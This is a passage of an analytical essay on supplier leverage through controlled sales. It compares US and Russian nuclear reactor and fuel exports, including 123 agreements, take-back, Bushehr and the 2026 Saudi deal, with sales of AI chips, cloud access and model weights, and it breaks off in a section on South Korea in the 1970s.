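# Supplier leverage through controlled sales: nuclear fuel and the American AI stack

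## What is sold and how a sale becomes leverage

Supplier leverage is the power to change a buyer's conduct by threatening to withhold something the buyer needs and cannot soon replace. Governments have pursued it most deliberately in nuclear energy. From the 1950s the United States sold other countries reactors and the enriched uranium to run them, and Russia later did the same. These were controlled sales, which carry conditions on use, inspection, resale or return. They fall between refusing to sell and free trade.

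American officials and chip makers now reason in a similar way about artificial intelligence. Some of them, most visibly Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang, want to sell older AI chips to China, and the US government promotes complete AI systems to partner countries. In both cases, advocates hope that buyers who build on American technology will keep needing it. This strategy can fail if the buyer gradually becomes less dependent by finding another supplier or learning to make the product at home, or if the product gives the buyer the capability that the seller meant to control.

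*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that look to nuclear history for lessons about AI. Several treat advanced chips like fissile material, as a physical input that governments can restrict. Critics reply that nuclear weapons are a narrow military technology, whereas AI is digital, hard to detect and has uses across the economy. Hatz accepts these differences but still thinks the comparison is worthwhile, because it is useful to learn that a successful nuclear policy would fail for AI. The differences that matter most for supplier leverage are what is sold, how long it lasts and whether the seller can take it back.

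### Reactors and their fuel

A power reactor makes heat by splitting atoms of uranium-235, the form of uranium that readily sustains a chain reaction. Natural uranium is only about 0.7 per cent uranium-235. Most of the world's reactors use ordinary water as coolant and need a higher share. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for the US Congress, gave the requirement as 2 to 3 per cent when it reviewed the American fuel trade of 1974. The usual figure now is somewhat higher.

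Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235. In the American plants of the 1970s, the customer normally delivered uranium hexafluoride, and the operators passed it as a gas through a long series of porous barriers, each of which let through slightly more of the lighter molecules. Most later plants spin the gas in centrifuges instead. Both processes can continue past reactor grade to the level needed for weapons and submarine fuel, which is more than 90 per cent uranium-235 by GAO's account. The three American plants began as defence facilities, and civil fuel only later became their main business. A plant that has enriched uranium to 4 per cent has already done well over half the separation work needed for weapons-grade material. A supplier would therefore much rather sell a country low-enriched uranium, which contains less than 20 per cent uranium-235, than see it build an enrichment plant.

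A second path to a weapon starts inside the reactor. Most of the fuel is uranium-238, some of which absorbs neutrons and turns into plutonium. The plutonium stays in the spent fuel, mixed with highly radioactive waste, until someone separates it chemically, a step called reprocessing. Separated plutonium can be used in bombs or recycled as reactor fuel. In 1974 the US Atomic Energy Commission, which then ran the enrichment plants, estimated that recycling it could sustain power stations with a combined capacity of about 44,000 megawatts.

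A supplier has reason to care about fuel both before and after the buyer burns it. Safeguards use accounting and inspections to check whether nuclear material stays in peaceful use. A take-back term returns spent fuel to the supplier, so the buyer doesn't keep the plutonium in it. A consent right lets the supplier approve or forbid later steps such as reprocessing. Before significant nuclear exports, US law requires a government-to-government agreement, called a 123 agreement after the section of the Atomic Energy Act that governs it.

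### Chips, cloud services and models

The AI stack consists of the chips, data centres, cloud service, models and applications that make up a working AI system. A seller can offer these layers together or separately.

AI chips, the bottom layer of the stack, are processors that do huge numbers of simple calculations in parallel. A developer's compute is the amount of calculation available to it. Developers need compute to train a model, which means adjusting its parameters, or weights, until it performs well on large bodies of data. They need more each time someone uses the model. A country short of chips can still train and run models, but it trains fewer or smaller ones and serves fewer people. Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, improves them every year or two, which makes it possible to sell some customers a trailing chip, one or more generations behind the best, and keep the newest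 for others. The H20 and H200 were trailing chips by 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security, an office of the US Commerce Department, licenses exports of such chips.

Software also ties buyers to a supplier. Programmers have written much of the world's AI code for CUDA, Nvidia's programming software, so a company that moves to another maker's chips has to rewrite and retest its code and retrain its engineers. Switching nuclear fuel suppliers poses a milder version of the same problem, because the new fuel assemblies must fit the reactor and satisfy its regulator.

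Buyers can use AI without owning chips. Cloud companies rent out compute by the hour from their own data centres, and the developer of a closed model sells access to it over the internet while keeping the weights (the trained parameters) on its own machines. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model and run it without the developer's continuing consent. Distillation falls between closed and open, because a developer who trains one model on the outputs of another transfers some of the other model's ability without obtaining its weights.

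Each of these layers gives some parties leverage over others. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) lists several forms of company power, including licensing terms, proprietary software and the choice of which countries to support. It adds that dependence on foreign models and cloud services can narrow a government's choices even when nobody makes a threat. Less famous companies also have power, since the makers of memory, packaging and production tools can hold up the chip designers.

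### Why trade gives power

The modern theory of such dependence begins with Albert Hirschman's *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945), written soon after Germany had used trade to press its smaller neighbours. Hirschman separated two effects of foreign trade on national power. The supply effect comes from imports that make a country stronger. The influence effect comes from a partner's fear of losing the trade, and the more the partner gains from trading, the more it has to fear. In a controlled sale, the buyer benefits from the supply effect, while the seller hopes to benefit from the influence effect.

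*Putting Economics Back Into Geoeconomics* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2025) traces Hirschman's argument to Adam Smith, who knew that trade could create political dependence but blamed trade restrictions for it. Smith expected free trade to run "in a great number of small channels", so that closing any one of them would matter little. Hirschman did not share that confidence. In the early 1970s, the United States was the only country that supplied uranium enrichment to others on a large scale, so the trade in enriched uranium did not run in the small channels Smith expected.

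The risk to a buyer depends on how easily it can replace its imports, as well as how much it imports. Keohane and Nye (2012), in *Power and interdependence*, first published in 1977, distinguish sensitivity from vulnerability. Sensitivity is the harm an outside change does before a country alters its policies, and vulnerability is the harm that remains afterwards. Two countries may each import 35 per cent of their oil and suffer equally in the first months of a price rise, but if one can switch to domestic sources at moderate cost and the other cannot, only the second is badly vulnerable. Similarly, the United States imported about 85 per cent of its bauxite, the ore of aluminium, but this did not show that bauxite exporters had power over it. That would depend on how much a substitute would cost and how long it would take to introduce.

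The grain trade of 1972 to 1975 shows this distinction between rivals. Soviet purchases pushed American grain prices up sharply, so the American economy was sensitive to them. But the United States had the advantage as the seller. If the trade stopped, it could store its grain, let domestic prices fall or give more food aid, while the Soviet Union would have to slaughter livestock and eat less meat. Keohane and Nye add that Washington could use the trade as a bargaining tool only as long as interest groups with a stake in more trade did not control the policy. This condition matters for any seller of chips or reactors, because exporters who depend on a sale will resist a decision to stop it.

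Clayton and colleagues argue that a target complies only if compliance leaves it no worse off than refusal, a requirement economists call a participation constraint. The stronger party can threaten to make refusal worse or offer to make compliance better, and the most it can demand is the gap between the two. One of their examples of technology used in this way is the US–India nuclear deal, which offered India commercial nuclear technology in return for its integration into non-proliferation efforts. The force of a refusal to sell depends on whether the target has substitutes. In their account, the threat to keep from China the machines that the Dutch company ASML makes for printing advanced chips is powerful only to the extent that China cannot buy or build something close.

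Keohane and Nye and the economists mainly consider a seller and a buyer. Farrell and Newman (2019), in *Weaponised interdependence*, consider the structure of whole networks. Payments, data and supply chains tend to converge on a few hubs because each new user gains by joining where others already are. Most of these hubs are in rich countries, above all the United States. A state with authority over a hub can cut others off, which they call the chokepoint effect. It can also watch what passes through, which they call the panopticon effect, after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which a few guards could observe everybody.

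The two effects can occur separately. In financial messaging, the United States and its allies could both gather information and cut others off. Over the internet, the United States could gather information on a vast scale, but no domestic institution had the power to order American companies to cut others out of the network. Control of a hub is therefore not enough without a legal means of using it. The same applies to a controlled sale, where the supplier can observe the buyer through an inspector's access or a cloud provider's records and deny supply through export licensing. Where supply is dispersed, as in the international oil market, there is no hub to control.

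### The case that coercion teaches buyers to leave

In all these accounts, the buyer can do something about its position, and critics of economic coercion build on that. Even Farrell and Newman expect states that fear the chokepoint to isolate themselves from the network or build around it. States stay in a network, they argue, only while the benefits outweigh the drawbacks. They cite the 2018 US decision to cut the Chinese telecommunications company ZTE off from American suppliers, which appears to have led Beijing to seriously reconsider China's reliance on foreign chips.

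*Hard Then, Harder Now*, a 2025 article, extends the objection using the record of CoCom, the committee through which the United States and its allies restricted technology sales to the Soviet bloc from 1949 to 1994. It argues that over time, targets adapt and evade restrictions while the coalition of suppliers weakens. The Soviet Union obtained technology by smuggling, spying and buying through third countries. It lagged more because its economy could not absorb what it got than because it lacked technology. China absorbs technology far better. The article points to Huawei, another Chinese telecommunications company under American restrictions. Commentators had declared it crippled, but it recovered with its own innovations and operating system.

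Clayton and colleagues show that a threat loses force when it is expected, because firms shift production home before anyone carries it out. Promises of reward have a weaker effect of this kind, since a buyer who refuses is no worse off than without the offer. Sellers have a motive to slow buyers' efforts to diversify, and *Hosting is not capturing* (2026) observes that those who hold a hub resist such efforts by their dependents. The most effective way to do so may be to supply their own product cheaply and reliably.

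A buyer may not need to diversify much to weaken a supplier's leverage. Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger estimate in *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation* that a dominant country's power rises disproportionately as it approaches control of the entire supply of an input. A modest second source can therefore remove much of that power while most of the trade continues.

This evidence does not settle whether to sell or refuse, because CoCom and the measures against Huawei were denials. An advocate of controlled sales can cite them as reasons to keep selling, since a customer who can buy good chips has less commercial reason to pay for worse ones. But governments also spend money out of fear, and if a sale comes with a visible threat to end it, a government may finance a domestic industry even while its companies keep buying from abroad. Adaptation also takes time, which a supplier may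 be able to use. An American defence official estimated in 1978 that export controls had contributed to a US lead over the Soviet Union in electronics of two to five years. Leverage that lasts five years is useful for stopping something within that period, but much less useful as a permanent arrangement.

### A simple model of the threat

A small formula makes these arguments easier to apply to particular cases. It is a deliberate simplification, and none of the works above proposes it. A threat to cut off supply changes the buyer's conduct when

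p × L × (R − S) > V

Here p is the chance that the supplier carries out the threat, and L is the buyer's loss for each month without the good. R is the number of months the buyer needs to replace the supplier, S is the number of months its stocks will last, and V is the value the buyer places on the forbidden activity. After a cut-off, the buyer uses its stocks for S months and then loses L a month until the replacement arrives in month R. The formula applies only if R is greater than S. Otherwise the replacement arrives by the time the stocks run out, and the threat gives the supplier no leverage.

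In an invented example, the buyer sees a 50 per cent chance that the threat is real (p), a shortage would cost it $100 million a month (L), replacing the supplier would take 36 months (R), and its stocks would last 12 months (S). It therefore faces a 24-month shortage and an expected loss of $1.2 billion, and will give up an activity that it values at $500 million to avoid them. If a rival supplier cuts R to 15 months, the shortage shrinks to three months and the expected loss to $150 million, so the buyer goes ahead with the activity. The replacement time has fallen by 58 per cent but the leverage by almost 88 per cent, because stocks cover 12 of the remaining 15 months. (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger estimate a different mechanism, though it leads to a similar conclusion.) Without a rival, the buyer could have reduced the leverage by the same amount by raising its stocks from 12 months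 to 33.

The theory of chokepoints fits these terms fairly well. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* argues that chokepoint power depends on switching costs, inventories, and the time needed to qualify a new product and to build new capacity, as well as on market share. Inventories are S, and both times are part of R. Switching costs in money have no term of their own and would add to the buyer's loss.

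The probability p depends on whether the supplier finds out about the forbidden activity and whether it is then willing to act. If inspectors would detect the activity half the time, and the supplier's government would then stop deliveries half the time, p is 0.25 and the leverage falls from $1.2 billion to $600 million. The buyer must also believe that complying will keep the supply open. Suppose it puts the chance of a cut-off at 0.5 if it disobeys and 0.3 if it complies, perhaps because the supplier's policy changes with every election. Only the difference, 0.2, gives it a reason to comply, so the leverage falls from $1.2 billion to $480 million. A supplier known for erratic cut-offs may therefore have little influence over its customers, even if they fear losing their supply.

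V and L depend on politics as much as on commerce. A government that fears invasion may care more about having a nuclear weapon than about any electricity bill. Keohane and Nye note that the weaker side in a dispute often has the stronger commitment and may be more willing to suffer, as the United States found when it tried to coerce North Vietnam. Pressure can also provoke retaliation. They cite the American economic embargo of 1940–41, which exploited a real Japanese vulnerability and which Japan answered by attacking Pearl Harbor and the Philippines. The formula accounts for that risk, and for the supplier's own lost sales, only insofar as they make the supplier hesitate and so lower p.

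### Fuel, chips, access and weights

Goods differ in what happens on the day after a cut-off. The figures below are again invented, with p at 0.5 throughout.

| What the buyer depends on | L, loss per month | R, months to replace | S, months of stock | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor fuel | $100 million | 36 | 12 | $1.2 billion |
| New AI chips, with older ones installed | $20 million | 36 | 0 | $360 million |
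| Cloud or closed model, with rivals available | $100 million | 6 | 0 | $300 million |
| Cloud or closed model, without rivals | $100 million | 36 | 0 | $1.8 billion |
| Weights already downloaded | none | – | – | none |

A typical light-water reactor needs a fresh batch of fuel every year or two, so both sides know when the buyer will need more. The reactor is expensive, runs for decades, and produces nothing without fuel, which gives the fuel seller leverage over the whole investment. Buyers understood this, so the Atomic Energy Commission's policy was to assure them of fuel for the expected economic life of the plant. As in any controlled sale, the assurance that made the reactor easier to sell also made a threat to cut off supply harder to believe.

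Chips are durable, so after a cut-off a data centre goes on training and running models for years with the chips it already has, on power that the buyer generates at home. The buyer at first loses growth, spare parts and support, which is why the monthly loss in the table begins at once but is smaller. The loss increases as the installed chips age and as competitors elsewhere get better ones. If the buyer needed no growth and its chips would last 48 months, a 36-month replacement time would leave the seller with no leverage. In this respect chips resemble an enrichment plant more than fissile material, because they are productive equipment that the owner can use for many purposes. Nuclear suppliers were most reluctant to part with that kind of equipment.

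Access to a cloud service or a closed model is revocable. The provider can end it within minutes, and the customer has no stock to fall back on. But leverage also depends on how easily the customer can switch suppliers. As the two cloud rows show, a customer that can move its work to another provider in six months is in a better position than one that buys fuel from a monopolist. The seller can also observe at least some of what the customer does. That should raise the chance of detection, though a customer that knows this will be reluctant to put sensitive work there.

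A developer cannot recall weights once a buyer has downloaded them, and the buyer can run the model on any suitable machine for as long as it likes. The developer can still withhold the next model, which gives it some leverage if the buyer badly wants that model. Distillation also puts part of a closed model's ability beyond the developer's recall.

### Conditions for leverage

A controlled sale must meet six conditions to give the supplier lasting control, and each can be tested against the nuclear record and recent chip sales.

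1. The supplier dominates the market, alone or with others who will act with it. A competitor willing to sell on easier terms is the clearest sign of failure.
2. The buyer's need continues after the first delivery. Fuel meets this condition almost by definition, while chips meet it only as long as the buyer wants more or better ones.
3. No substitute is available quickly, whether from a rival, from domestic industry or out of a stockpile.
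4. The supplier can enforce its terms, which requires both a way to see violations and a legal power to respond to them.
5. The threat is credible, and so is the promise to keep supplying a buyer who complies. Exporters' profits, alliances and long-term contracts all bear on this.
6. The product does not itself confer the capability that the supplier fears.

The formula roughly captures the first five but omits the sixth, because it counts what the buyer would lose from a cut-off and not what the buyer has already gained from the sale. *Hard Then, Harder Now* describes a case in which that gain was the problem. The Japanese company Toshiba and the Norwegian company Kongsberg sold the Soviet Union advanced milling machinery in breach of CoCom's rules. In 1987 American intelligence analysts found unusually advanced propellers on Soviet submarines, which made the boats much quieter and harder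 for NATO to track. Refusing to sell more machines after that could not reverse the improvement.

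## The terms on which reactors and fuel were sold

### From secrecy to conditional sales

The United States at first refused to share its nuclear knowledge. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made atomic information secret, even from Britain, a partner in the wartime bomb project. Washington also tried covertly to gain control of all the world's exploitable uranium. *A history of non-proliferation efforts*, published in 1983 by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), describes how American officials gave this up when they learned that uranium existed in many more places than they had thought.

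Secrecy did not stop the Soviet Union from testing a bomb in 1949, and SIPRI finds that it had no demonstrable effect on Soviet progress. Britain followed in 1952, using plutonium from graphite reactors that ran on natural uranium and so needed no enrichment. American policy changed how Britain developed its weapons, and perhaps when, but did not prevent it from building them. Washington refused to help Britain build an enrichment plant, and Britain was slow to build its own. For lack of highly enriched uranium, British engineers had to design a hydrogen bomb with a trigger made only of plutonium, which they tested successfully in 1957.

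By 1953 several European countries had civilian nuclear programmes over which the United States had no say. In his Atoms for Peace speech to the United Nations that December, President Eisenhower offered American help to any country that wanted nuclear energy for peaceful purposes. SIPRI calls the new policy "control by co-operation". Its advocates could argue that secrecy no longer protected much, since the Soviet Union had already mastered the technology. The administration also wanted a political success against Moscow. After a bitter fight in Washington, Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, which permitted controlled exports of nuclear equipment, materials and know-how.

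### What Washington sold and what it kept

The first sales were of research reactors. A government signed an agreement, sent engineers to train at American laboratories such as Argonne, and acquired a reactor. Washington would pay half the cost, up to $350,000, and the Atomic Energy Commission leased out the fuel. Early agreements limited each country to 6 kilograms of uranium-235, in uranium enriched to no more than 20 per cent, and required it to return the used fuel elements. Power reactors came later and needed low-enriched uranium by the tonne. In exchange for reactors and fuel, buyers promised peaceful use and admitted American inspectors. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, gradually took over the inspections.

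The United States did not sell enrichment technology. According to SIPRI, this was because a national enrichment plant could give its owner direct access to weapons-grade uranium and would end the owner's dependence on American fuel.

The first problem was serious because an enrichment plant just large enough to fuel one large power reactor could, after some rearrangement, make material for 19 bombs a year. Engineers measure enrichment effort in separative work units. Such a reactor needs about 20 tonnes of fresh fuel a year, and enriching that much uranium to 4 per cent takes roughly 105,000 units if the waste still contains 0.3 per cent uranium-235. The IAEA treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235 as enough for one bomb, and producing it as 90 per cent enriched uranium takes about 5,400 units. A plant that could make material for only one bomb a year would meet about 5 per cent of the reactor's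 needs, so a country may be able to build a weapon long before it can stop importing fuel.

The second reason was dependence, which Washington expected to back up its inspectors. An inspector can report that a government has diverted fuel but cannot prevent it. But the owner of a reactor would soon need more fuel, and for years only the United States could sell it on a large scale. In the formula introduced earlier, inspection raised p, the chance of a cut-off, and the enrichment monopoly kept R, the time needed to replace the supplier, long. A buyer with its own enrichment plant would face the same inspectors but lose much less from a cut-off.

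The United States tried to limit the spread of uranium enrichment. In 1955 it objected to British help for a French enrichment plant, and the British withdrew. It then discouraged a joint European plant by offering western Europe cheap enriched uranium, which it could do because its own plants had far more capacity than the military needed. In 1960 it classified its centrifuge research and asked Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands to do the same. France built a plant anyway. SIPRI concludes that the policy delayed the spread of enrichment but did not stop it.

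The Soviet Union also supplied research reactors and materials to its allies, but it withheld enrichment technology from all of them except China. It helped China build an enrichment plant until it ended nuclear assistance in 1959. China kept what it had already received, completed the plant without Soviet help, and in 1964 exploded a bomb made with highly enriched uranium. The Soviet Union exported no more enrichment technology for decades.

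### The terms of a 123 agreement

Section 123 of the 1954 Act originally required fairly little. The buyer had to guarantee that it would maintain the agreed safeguards, keep the supplied items out of weapons and other military uses, and not pass them on without authorization. In 1974, India exploded a nuclear device and called it peaceful, which showed the weakness of a promise about weapons. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978 ruled out any nuclear explosive, whatever its stated purpose, and added most of the other terms now in force. The Arms Control Association (2026), a Washington group that opposes the new Saudi agreement, lists nine requirements in the current law.

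| What the buyer accepts | What the United States can do after delivery |
|---|---|
| Permanent safeguards on supplied material and equipment | Insist on inspection even after the agreement expires |
| IAEA safeguards on all its peaceful nuclear activities, if it has no nuclear weapons | Rely on inspection of material it did not supply |
| No explosive or military use | Treat such use as a breach and stop supplying |
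| American consent before enrichment or reprocessing | Refuse, or approve on conditions |
| American approval for highly enriched uranium and plutonium | Decide where and how the buyer keeps them |
| American consent before any transfer to others | Block a resale or choose its destination |
| Adequate physical security | Object to poor protection against theft |
| A right of return | Demand supplied items back after a nuclear test or a breach of safeguards |
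| The same terms for plants built with transferred technology | Apply these rights to later copies |

The consent rights also cover material produced with supplied equipment. A buyer that loads Russian fuel into an American reactor still needs American consent to separate the resulting plutonium. The United States has no consent right over centrifuges that the buyer builds itself and feeds with its own uranium. IAEA safeguards apply to such a plant, but inspectors can apply them only if they know the plant exists.

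Consent to reprocessing matters most for plutonium. Under the 1978 Act, officials must give particular weight to "timely warning", which means learning of a diversion early enough to respond before the buyer can turn the plutonium into a bomb. Buyers dislike having their long-term plans depend on a series of American decisions, and some have negotiated approval in advance. Japan has advance approval for reprocessing in its civil programme, so the United States has given up deciding case by case. South Korea's agreement allows enrichment below 20 per cent if a joint commission approves. According to the Arms Control Association, the Trump administration dropped American opposition to this in November 2025, though it does not plan to transfer enrichment technology.

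The right of return is hard to enforce. A government that has just tested a bomb has little reason to hand over its reactor fuel, and the supplier cannot ship spent fuel without heavily shielded casks and the co-operation of the country that holds it. A working power reactor is in practice impossible to send back. The right mainly gives the supplier a legal claim to the material and a further ground for ending supply.

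Under the 1978 Act, a country without nuclear weapons had two years to accept safeguards on all its nuclear activities if it wanted to keep receiving major American exports, even if its existing agreement required less. A nuclear test or a material breach would end exports unless the president granted a waiver. Congress also promised reliable fuel to countries that met the conditions and told the president to renegotiate older agreements. The Act made a cut-off more automatic, but it also showed buyers that Washington might change the terms after they had built their reactors. That made its promise of reliable fuel less credible and gave buyers a reason to look for other suppliers.

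Christopher Ford, who ran the State Department bureau that negotiated such agreements during the first Trump administration, counts 26 of them covering 50 countries in *Negotiating Nuclear Security*. His account of China shows how much depends on enforcement. The Obama administration concluded a new agreement with China in 2015, arguing that it would help to manage the risk of diversion to military programmes. According to Ford, American officials later found that China was using Western reactor-design software for its navy's nuclear propulsion. In October 2018 the United States imposed a presumption of denial on many transfers that it had previously allowed, but this could not take back the software China already had.

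### Take-back and the right to demand return

A supplier can use a right of return only after a breach, but under a take-back arrangement it routinely removes the plutonium before any dispute starts. It must then accept highly radioactive waste on its own territory, which is a major reason few suppliers have offered take-back.

The Soviet Union took back spent fuel from power reactors that it built in eastern Europe and Finland. Finnish shipments ended in 1996, after Finland banned the export of nuclear waste. In 2001 Russia changed its law to allow more imports of foreign spent fuel, and its state nuclear company, Rosatom, has since offered to take back some customers' fuel. But buyers can negotiate this term. The 1988 agreement for Soviet reactors at Kudankulam in India provided for the return of the spent fuel, and a later revision let India keep it.

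The United States has never run a comparable service for power reactors. In 1977 the Carter administration offered to store limited quantities of foreign spent fuel, but nothing came of the plan, and the country still has no permanent repository for its own.

American take-back has instead dealt mainly with research reactors. Many of these ran on highly enriched uranium, and their spent fuel can still contain uranium suitable for weapons, which is often a greater worry than the plutonium. Routine returns of this fuel lapsed in 1988. The Energy Department resumed them in 1996 for about 40 countries, sending the fuel to government sites in South Carolina and Idaho. These shipments did not cover the much larger stocks of spent fuel at power stations. A country with an American power reactor normally keeps its spent fuel, subject to inspection and to American consent over reprocessing.

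Even under a take-back agreement, some plutonium always remains at the reactor because the fuel must cool for several years. A 1,000-megawatt reactor produces roughly 200 kilograms of plutonium a year, and the IAEA counts 8 kilograms as enough for one bomb. If each batch waits five years, about a tonne is on site at any time. The owner would need a reprocessing plant to use it, so take-back works best alongside a ban on reprocessing.

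### Bushehr

Russia tried fuel take-back with Iran, which many governments distrusted. A subsidiary of Germany's Siemens began building the Bushehr power station, on the Gulf coast, in 1975 and abandoned it after the 1979 revolution. In 1995 Russia agreed to complete a reactor of about 1,000 megawatts there. Russian officials also discussed selling Iran a centrifuge plant, but President Yeltsin dropped the idea after the United States objected.

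A fuel agreement signed in February 2005 required Russia to supply low-enriched fuel and Iran to return it after use. Moscow saw this as an answer to the charge that the reactor would give Iran plutonium. Russia sent the first fuel, about 82 tonnes under IAEA seals, in eight shipments between December 2007 and January 2008. The reactor first supplied the Iranian grid in September 2011.

Russia's fuel shipments to Iran were late, and the reason is disputed. In 2007 the Russian side blamed missed payments. Press reports claimed that Russian officials had privately told Iran to suspend enrichment before it could receive the fuel, which Moscow denied. If Russia did set that condition, it did not enforce it, and delivered the fuel while Iran was still enriching. President George W. Bush supported the delivery and argued that Iran did not need to make its own fuel if Russia supplied it.

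Iranian leaders argued that they could not rely on foreign suppliers. According to SIPRI, Iran acquired an effective 10 per cent interest in Eurodif, a French-led enrichment company, in 1975. The Islamic Republic never received enriched uranium from it. This grievance was also convenient for a government that wanted enrichment for other reasons, and nobody outside Tehran can say how much it influenced Iran's decisions.

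The Russian agreement covered Bushehr's fuel, and the IAEA has reported no diversion of that fuel. The agreement placed no limit on the separate plant at Natanz, where Iran enriched its own uranium in centrifuges based on designs from the network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan. Iran reached 3.5 per cent enrichment in 2006, 20 per cent in 2010 and 60 per cent in 2021. Around 2010 its centrifuges could perform a few thousand separative work units a year, which was a few per cent of what Bushehr needed but enough for one bomb in a year or two if Iran had chosen to make one.

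Iran therefore could not quickly replace Russia as a supplier, but Russia still had little power over Iran's enrichment. Bushehr provides less than 2 per cent of Iran's electricity, and before 2011 it provided none, so Iran stood to lose little from a cut-off. Iran's leaders valued their enrichment programme enough to endure sanctions that cost far more. A 123 agreement with standard terms would have had much the same gap, since its consent rights would not have covered Natanz either.

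### The Emirati and Saudi agreements

The 2009 agreement between the United States and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) addressed this gap. The UAE promised not to enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel on its territory, whoever supplied the technology. If it broke the promise, the United States could end co-operation and demand the return of what it had supplied. The UAE may send spent fuel to France or Britain for storage or reprocessing. It bought its four power reactors from South Korea, but the Korean design drew on American technology, so the sale still needed American approval.

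The UAE also accepted the IAEA's Additional Protocol. Ordinary safeguards concentrate on nuclear material that a country has declared, and the discovery of secret work in Iraq and North Korea in the early 1990s showed how much could go undetected. The protocol lets inspectors visit places that have no nuclear material, such as centrifuge workshops, and seek access to undeclared sites. It complements a ban on enrichment because inspectors who find a centrifuge plant do not have to prove what it is for to establish a violation.

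American officials call this combination the "gold standard". Menton (2026) finds in *Is the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal Moving From the Gold Standard* that only two of the 26 agreements in force, those with the UAE and Taiwan, meet it. The Additional Protocol by itself is much more common. Among American nuclear partners, only Argentina and Brazil lack it, and they have their own regional inspection arrangement.

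Saudi Arabia refused both parts for more than a decade. Ford recalls repeated attempts to persuade Saudi negotiators during the first Trump administration. In November 2025 the two governments declared negotiations complete. The Congressional Research Service (2026) quotes the White House saying that American companies would be the kingdom's "partners of choice". The energy ministers signed the agreement in July 2026, and the administration sent it to Congress on 24 August.

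The 30-year agreement with Saudi Arabia does not commit the United States to supplying enrichment technology, but it sets out a process that could lead to it. The two governments will first spend two years studying whether enrichment makes sense. If they then agree in writing, enrichment could begin at up to 5 per cent uranium-235, and a second study could raise the limit to 20 per cent. By the time uranium reaches 20 per cent, a plant has done roughly nine-tenths of the work needed for weapons-grade material. The agreement excludes the transfer of certain secret data, including centrifuge designs. Press reports describe a possible "black box" plant that Americans would build and run in Saudi Arabia without giving Saudi staff access to the machines.

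A black box would protect the designs only while the Americans controlled the building. The Arms Control Association points out that a Saudi government could seize the plant after a quarrel, and that useful information might leak during the study or through the kingdom's nuclear regulator. These risks matter because Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman said in 2018 that Saudi Arabia would seek a bomb if Iran developed one. *Trump Adds Conditions to U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Cooperation Deal* (Davenport, 2026) notes that the United States has never supplied enrichment technology under a nuclear cooperation agreement. It also cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that Saudi Arabia could pursue enrichment alone or with another country after ten years if the study goes against it. Two side letters that may settle the point remain classified.

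In place of the Additional Protocol, the two countries wrote a bilateral safeguards agreement for the IAEA to carry out. Inspectors could visit listed sites at 24 hours' notice, or two hours' if they were already there, and take environmental samples. These powers are stronger than those under ordinary safeguards, but they apply mainly where Saudi Arabia co-operates with the United States. In a November 2026 brief urging senators to vote the agreement down, the Arms Control Association objects that inspectors would have no assured access to undeclared sites or to centrifuge research that uses no uranium. A secret programme would probably start at such sites or with such research, so this objection is more serious than the argument over notice periods.

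The U.S. Department of Energy defends the package in *United States and Saudi Arabia Reach Historic Nuclear Cooperation Agreement* (2026), citing high non-proliferation standards and the benefit to American industry. Leverage is another argument for it. Russia and China sell reactors without asking for as much, and Ford argues that even the minimum legal terms are better than no agreement. Saudi Arabia had already sought bids from Russian, Chinese, French and South Korean companies for its first two power reactors. If it buys American reactors instead, Washington gains decades of inspection and consent rights.

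This argument is much stronger for reactors than for enrichment. Menton observes that neither Russia nor China has shown much interest in giving its customers enrichment technology, so an American refusal would not obviously hand that business to a rival. A Saudi enrichment plant would also reduce the dependence that the reactor sale is supposed to create. Rosatom prefers to sell fuel for the life of its reactors, while the American agreement could help a customer make its own. The immediate danger is smaller than some headlines suggest, because Saudi Arabia has no power reactor to fuel and the American energy secretary, Chris Wright, has said there is no near-term reason to bring enrichment there.

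After the signing, President Trump insisted that Saudi Arabia join the Abraham Accords, under which several Arab states recognised Israel. The agreement contains no such condition. When a supplier adds demands after signing, the buyer is less confident that it will keep receiving fuel if it follows the written terms.

In early December 2026 the U.S.-Saudi nuclear agreement was close to taking effect. Such agreements enter into force after 90 days of continuous congressional session unless Congress blocks them. The Express Tribune's *US senators expect vote soon on bid to block Saudi nuclear pact* (2026) reported that two Democratic senators, Jeff Merkley and Ed Markey, expected a vote within days on a resolution to block this one, but that the resolution was unlikely to pass both chambers. In *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026), the Arab Gulf States Institute in Washington expected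 the agreement to enter into force later that month, but said the Democratic majorities due to take over Congress in January could still make it difficult to carry out.

Approval may also reopen the Emirati agreement. In 2009 the UAE secured a clause that lets it seek new terms if the United States gives a neighbour a better deal. It has not used the clause, but a Saudi right to enrich would give it an obvious reason to.

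## Threats to cut off nuclear supply in South Korea, Taiwan and India

A supplier's written rights influence a buyer only if the buyer expects the supplier to use them. In the 1970s the United States threatened to cut off nuclear supplies to three governments that were building or running American reactors while doing other nuclear work that Washington wanted stopped. South Korea and Taiwan gave in, but India refused, and France took over supplying its fuel.

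### South Korea, 1975 to 1976

South Korea had little fuel of its own and was counting on imported reactors for its future electricity. The American company Westinghouse was building the country's first nuclear power station, Kori-1, and had won the order for a second, Kori-2. The United States would enrich the uranium for both. The Export-Import Bank, a US government bank that finances purchases of American goods, planned $249 million in credits for Kori-2. Kori-1 did not begin operating until 1978, so a halt to nuclear supply in 1975 would have delayed new power stations but not shut down any already running.

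South Korea also needed American protection against North Korea, which had begun to look less certain. In 1970 the Nixon administration decided to withdraw 20,000 of the 63,000 American troops there. *The United States and South Korea's Nuclear Weapons Program, 1974-1976, Part I* (Burr 2017), a guide to the declassified documents, cites research that treats this decision as a major reason for President Park Chung-hee's secret weapons programme.

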